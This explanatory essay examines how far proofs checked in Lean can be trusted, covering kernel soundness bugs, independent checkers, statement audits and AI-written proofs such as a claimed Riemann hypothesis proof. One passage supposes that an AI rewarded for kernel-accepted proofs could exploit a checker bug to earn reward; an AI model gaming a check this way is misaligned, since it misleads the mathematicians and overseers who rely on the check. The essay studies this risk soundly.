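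We still have to trust some things, including the consistency of the set theory behind the model, which the proof assumes. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. People who trust those axioms therefore have little reason to worry about the type theory. But Werner's result is only about the rules, and the July failure happened because the program didn't apply them correctly.

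The official Lean kernel also checked con-leche's consistency proof, which brings back the regress. If that kernel has another bug, it could in principle have accepted an invalid proof. The danger seems small, because Breitner supervised the work closely and anyone can run the same proof through other checkers.

The compiler that turns con-leche into a runnable program could also have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two rely on different compilers, so a compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both. This lowers c in the table, but only for compiler bugs. If the checking algorithm were wrong, con-ron would be wrong too. Since October 2026, Lean users have been able to check their work with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel by running `lake check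 --paranoid`.

### Were the worries misplaced?

Avigad and Harrison reported in 2014 that worries about bugs in the checker "seem misplaced" to researchers in the field. Mistakes in informal proofs come from gaps, faulty intuitions and forgotten special cases, and having to spell out every step for a computer exposes all of these. They concluded that even someone with lingering doubts about the checker should trust a formal proof far more than any referee's report.

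The record supported them for a long time. Developers did find soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems. But *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro 2016) quotes a 2016 email in which Paulson wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Carneiro replied that people usually demonstrate such a bug by proving a contradiction. In other words, they found a bug and then built a bad proof to display it, rather than finding a bad proof that people had been relying on.

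This is because people who formalize a theorem usually have an informal proof in hand and want to know whether it works. They don't want to get around the kernel, and they would learn nothing by doing so. To exploit the July bug, they would have had to bypass the front end deliberately.

An AI system that writes formal proofs is subject to part of the same discipline, since the kernel also rejects its proofs if they skip a step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, notes that three of the papers have since been retracted for a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. This fits Avigad and Harrison's argument, but it is weak evidence, because three papers picked at random from the 722 would all lack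 Lean code about one time in six.

The AI system may lack the human author's reason for not cheating. If its developers reward it for proofs that the kernel accepts, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one. AI is also good at finding such bugs. On July 22, three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean FRO released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Selsam's discoveries followed within days, and Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 when it found the text-cutting fault that it described in September. People reported all of these bugs and developers fixed them, so the same ability also makes the checkers better. But it is no longer safe to assume that a kernel bug will remain harmless until a specialist notices it.

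*陶哲轩在“害怕”什么?* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu about Hales's post, calls this period a "summer of soundness bugs". According to the article, Hales and Terence Tao, who published the post on his blog, worry about whether people will still understand why proofs hold and whether the whole chain of checking deserves trust.

The 2014 reply therefore still works for a person who formalizes a proof in good faith. An AI-written proof needs each step spelled out and also a fresh check, in isolation, by up-to-date kernels that have as little in common as possible. Xena rejects both the view that Lean code settles whether a proof is correct and the view that the July bug makes such code worthless.

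Rechecking is hardest for the proofs that need it most. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture at about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, has 13 million lines, about 26 times as many, and took 11 days. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at it, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. At least one Lean project has passed 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the current method of running external kernels does not scale to developments of that size.

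## Does the checked statement say what mathematicians mean?

However fast it runs, a kernel confirms only that a derivation ends in a particular formal statement. If that statement differs from the theorem people wanted, the derivation can be flawless and the theorem still unproved. Someone therefore has to do a statement audit, which means reading the statement and the definitions it uses and deciding whether they express the intended mathematics.

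### When `mul` is not multiplication

Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*. Suppose a library defines a function `mul` and proves that `mul x y = mul y x` for all x and y. If `mul` isn't multiplication, the proof doesn't show whether the order of multiplication matters.

To illustrate, here is a bad definition for the natural numbers, with a proof that Lean accepts:

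```
def mul (x y : Nat) : Nat := 0

example : ∀ x y, mul x y = mul y x := by
  intro x y
  rfl
```

This `mul` returns 0 for any numbers, so both sides of the equation are 0, and the derivation by `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself, is valid.

According to Avigad and colleagues, people gain confidence in a library's definitions by showing that they have all the expected properties. A multiplication function `mul` that always returned 0 would satisfy the distributive law, `mul x (y + z) = mul x y + mul x z`, because 0 = 0 + 0. But it would fail `mul x 1 = x` for every x except 0.

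Any function with those last two properties is multiplication, however its author defined it. The properties make `mul x 2` equal to `mul x 1 + mul x 1`, which is x + x, then `mul x 3` equal to x + x + x, and so on. They also make `mul x 0` equal to itself plus itself, so it must be 0. Richard Dedekind took the same approach to the natural numbers themselves in 1888, when he proved that any two systems satisfying his axioms have the same structure. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, sums up Dedekind's answer to what numbers are by saying they can be "anything that satisfies the axioms".

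Few definitions have such a short and complete list, so people also test them on cases they know. DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt to prove quadratic reciprocity in Isabelle, with a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. Because the theorem is about pairs of primes, it held trivially and the proof went through. Trying to prove that 3 is prime would have exposed the mistake. Sidharth Hariharan, a leader of the sphere-packing project, told DeDeo and Duede that such testing is "certainly not foolproof", because some errors appear only when somebody tries "something very bizarre or very deep".

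Other misstatements are less dangerous. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no honest proof of it will compile. Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to come to light in this way, whereas those that make it too weak only make the proof easier. An auditor should therefore look hardest for assumptions that nothing satisfies and conclusions that are too weak.

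### A definition that drops out

The article with the `mul` example is about S-two, a program from StarkWare that lets someone establish on a blockchain that a program ran to completion. S-two encodes the run as tables of numbers that must satisfy certain polynomial equations. For example, if each row of a table satisfies x₂ = x₁² and x₃ = x₂², then x₃ is the fourth power of x₁. A cryptographic certificate then shows that suitable tables exist.

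Avigad and colleagues used Lean to verify the link between the tables and the program. Their soundness theorem states that if the tables satisfy the equations, then a completed run exists. A completed run consists of a way to fill the machine's memory that is consistent with the public part, and a sequence of machine states that leads from the agreed start to the agreed end. Each state must follow from the one before, as defined by `NextState`.

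The theorem also has assumptions, and an auditor must read them as carefully as the conclusion. Avigad and colleagues rewrote in Lean the code that generates the equations for each component, and proved that these equations have their intended effect. They did not model the code that collects the components' messages and arranges them into further equations, so the theorem assumes that this code is correct. It also assumes that no memory address has two values, that the protocol's random numbers avoid a small set of unlucky choices, and that two large numbers are prime. The theorem is about the Lean version of the code, so somebody also has to trust that this version matches the original.

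Avigad and colleagues divided the work this way to focus on the parts where subtle errors were most likely. They found that an early version of S-two, not yet in production, lacked a check on the size of certain numbers. They also found that the security margin in part of the protocol was too small, and StarkWare's engineers increased it.

Auditing a specification can be much easier than auditing an implementation, as the machine's multiplication instruction shows. The specification is that z = x × y, ignoring multiples of a certain 252-bit prime. S-two has to enforce this with arithmetic on 31-bit numbers. Its engineers cut each large number into 28 pieces, used a method that needs fewer multiplications, and multiplied the result by a constant that makes the remainder easier to handle. A person has to understand the one-line specification, while Lean can check the rest.

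Readers of the soundness theorem must also trust that `NextState` correctly describes StarkWare's machine. But in earlier work Avigad and several of his colleagues had proved that certain programs, including one that validates digital signatures, do what they should when they run according to `NextState`. Joining the two results gives an argument like this:

- If suitable tables exist, the program has a completed run according to `NextState`.
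- If the program has a completed run according to `NextState`, the signature is valid.
- Therefore, if suitable tables exist, the signature is valid.

The conclusion doesn't mention `NextState`. If the definition of `NextState` were wrong, one of the two proofs would probably have failed. If both had passed anyway, the conclusion would still follow. Avigad and colleagues therefore call the definition "only a stepping stone" in applications of this kind. The argument requires both proofs to use the same definition, as theirs do. Someone still has to audit what the tables and the signature claim mean.

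Readers also don't have to audit definitions introduced partway through a long proof to know what the theorem says, unless the final statement uses them, directly or through other definitions. The work of an audit therefore depends on the statement, which can be very short even when the proof is very long.

### Simple statements and complex ones

Avigad (2023) writes in *Mathematics and the Formal Turn* that the match between formal and informal statements is "generally not a big concern" when the statement is elementary. His example is Thomas Bloom's theorem that any set of natural numbers with positive density contains finitely many numbers whose reciprocals add up to 1, as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 do. Positive density means, roughly, that the set makes up a fixed share of all natural numbers. Bloom and Bhavik Mehta had a Lean proof while Bloom's paper was still under review.

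When a statement depends on complex machinery, Avigad calls for a more careful audit. He points to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which began when Peter Scholze challenged people to formalize a theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen. Within six months a team had verified the part Scholze was unsure about, and it finished in July 2022. The theorem is about objects Clausen and Scholze had only recently introduced, so the team had to define them in Lean. To support the definitions, it also proved that they behaved as mathematicians would expect.

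The Kepler conjecture is much easier to state, but its formal proof is split between two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The HOL Light part assumes the list of combinatorial structures that the Isabelle part establishes. No single kernel checks both parts, so besides checking the final statement, an auditor has to confirm that the two versions of the list agree.

Some recent statements are harder to audit than either of these. The company Axiom has used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose proof had a gap for two decades. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of code contain the definitions that matter to the statement, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to no general family. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right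 is that Axiom's code proves it.

This argument is better than it sounds. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would weaken the theorem, and the checker would still accept the proof.

### Which proofs settled a doubt?

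Even a correct statement with a correct proof may add little if nobody doubted the theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) give the AI-written proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the sphere-packing theorem as examples. They think such proofs are valuable only if people can use them for further mathematics. The sphere-packing team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to throw it away and write a new version, still with AI's help.

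OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, have solutions that blow up in finite time, and published an informal proof together with one in Lean. Avigad and colleagues find the informal proof mostly incomprehensible, but because of the Lean proof they now see little doubt that the result is correct. They still call it "a mixed blessing", partly because of anger over how OpenAI obtained the result and credited other people's ideas. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it.

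A checked proof is most useful when people doubt the theorem but can easily read its statement. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the theorem had a formal proof by November 10, 2026. Almost anyone can understand what that proof establishes, though few people could have checked the 500 pages.

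OpenAI's October release requires more caution. Avigad and colleagues write that many of its pairs of informal and formal proofs "diverge in subtle or significant ways". Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but someone who saw the paper next to a successful check could easily assume that it did.

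### Reading "checked in Lean"

Xena proposes four questions to ask about any such claim, particularly if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first question is the statement audit, which needs someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Software can handle most of the checking for the others. The third differs from the first because a project could display a correct statement in one file and prove something else in another, or add an axiom that makes the proof easy.

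People soon had a chance to use these questions. On November 20, eight days after the post appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge explained the lack of a paper by saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

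The statement, however, was already in Mathlib, and it takes only two lines of Lean. In ordinary language, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The excluded negative numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long known about. Mathlib writes them as `-2 * (n + 1)` because n can be 0 and the list must start at −2. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

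That leaves the definition of `riemannZeta`. Mathlib includes proofs that the function equals the usual sum, 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so they determine the function, as the expected properties did for `mul`.

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passed all four of Xena's tests. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code. For the third test, they wrote a file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several kernels accepted the proof, which matters given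 the kernel bug in July.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib behind it matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had changed its definitions. Sutherland also used con-leche to compare the statements of this and four related theorems with what Alpöge's code proved. That comparison involved 51,692 definitions, theorems and other declarations, while the full proof had 1,468,418.

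The zeta function is not quite elementary, but this is still a favourable case by the distinction Avigad drew in 2023. People who did not work on the proof can work out what it proves without reading any of its 17 million lines.

### Did the computer check the same proof?

Even when the statement is right, the computer may have checked a different proof from the one in the paper. A formal proof of the result doesn't make a faulty argument for it valid, just as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is invalid even though it gives the correct answer, 1/4. DeDeo and Duede therefore want evidence that the two proofs use the same reasoning, as well as evidence that they prove the same theorem.

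When people formalize a paper, they usually work from a detailed plan based on its argument, so the two proofs are likely to correspond. They also leave many intermediate statements for others to compare. DeDeo and Duede count 17 named results in a paper proving the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture and at least 910 declarations in its Lean version. But an AI system may prove the theorem by a different argument, so for a paper in OpenAI's release, Lean code with the right statement can establish the theorem without showing that the paper's argument works. This problem doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis proof, which came without a paper.

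DeDeo and Duede conclude that evidence can support a match between a formal proof and an informal one, but deduction can never make it certain. This is reasonable for whole arguments, where people may disagree about what counts as the same idea. For some statements, though, very little doubt remains. Once someone has proved that `riemannZeta` has the two properties that determine the zeta function, the only thing left to confirm is that mathematicians have those same properties in mind, which they do.

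### What people should ask of AI

Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, makes a similar case for checking outside pure mathematics. He imagines a mayor who asks ChatGPT to design a bridge. The mayor can get attractive pictures without any mathematics, but a collapse would be disastrous, so the mayor would be wise to ask for the calculations too. Engineers could audit them by hand or with software they trust. In his essay of March 2026, Avigad says that mathematics lets people ask AI for justifications in a form "that we can check, query, and audit independently".

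The Riemann hypothesis proof largely fits this description. Anyone with a large enough computer can check it and see which axioms it uses, and a number theorist who knows Lean can audit the statement. Avigad's mayor has a harder job, because nobody has written the specification yet. The town must decide how much traffic the bridge should carry, whether it should have a footpath, and whether its location would harm some residents. Avigad argues that people often don't know what they want until they have reasoned about such questions together, and that they shouldn't leave that reasoning to AI.
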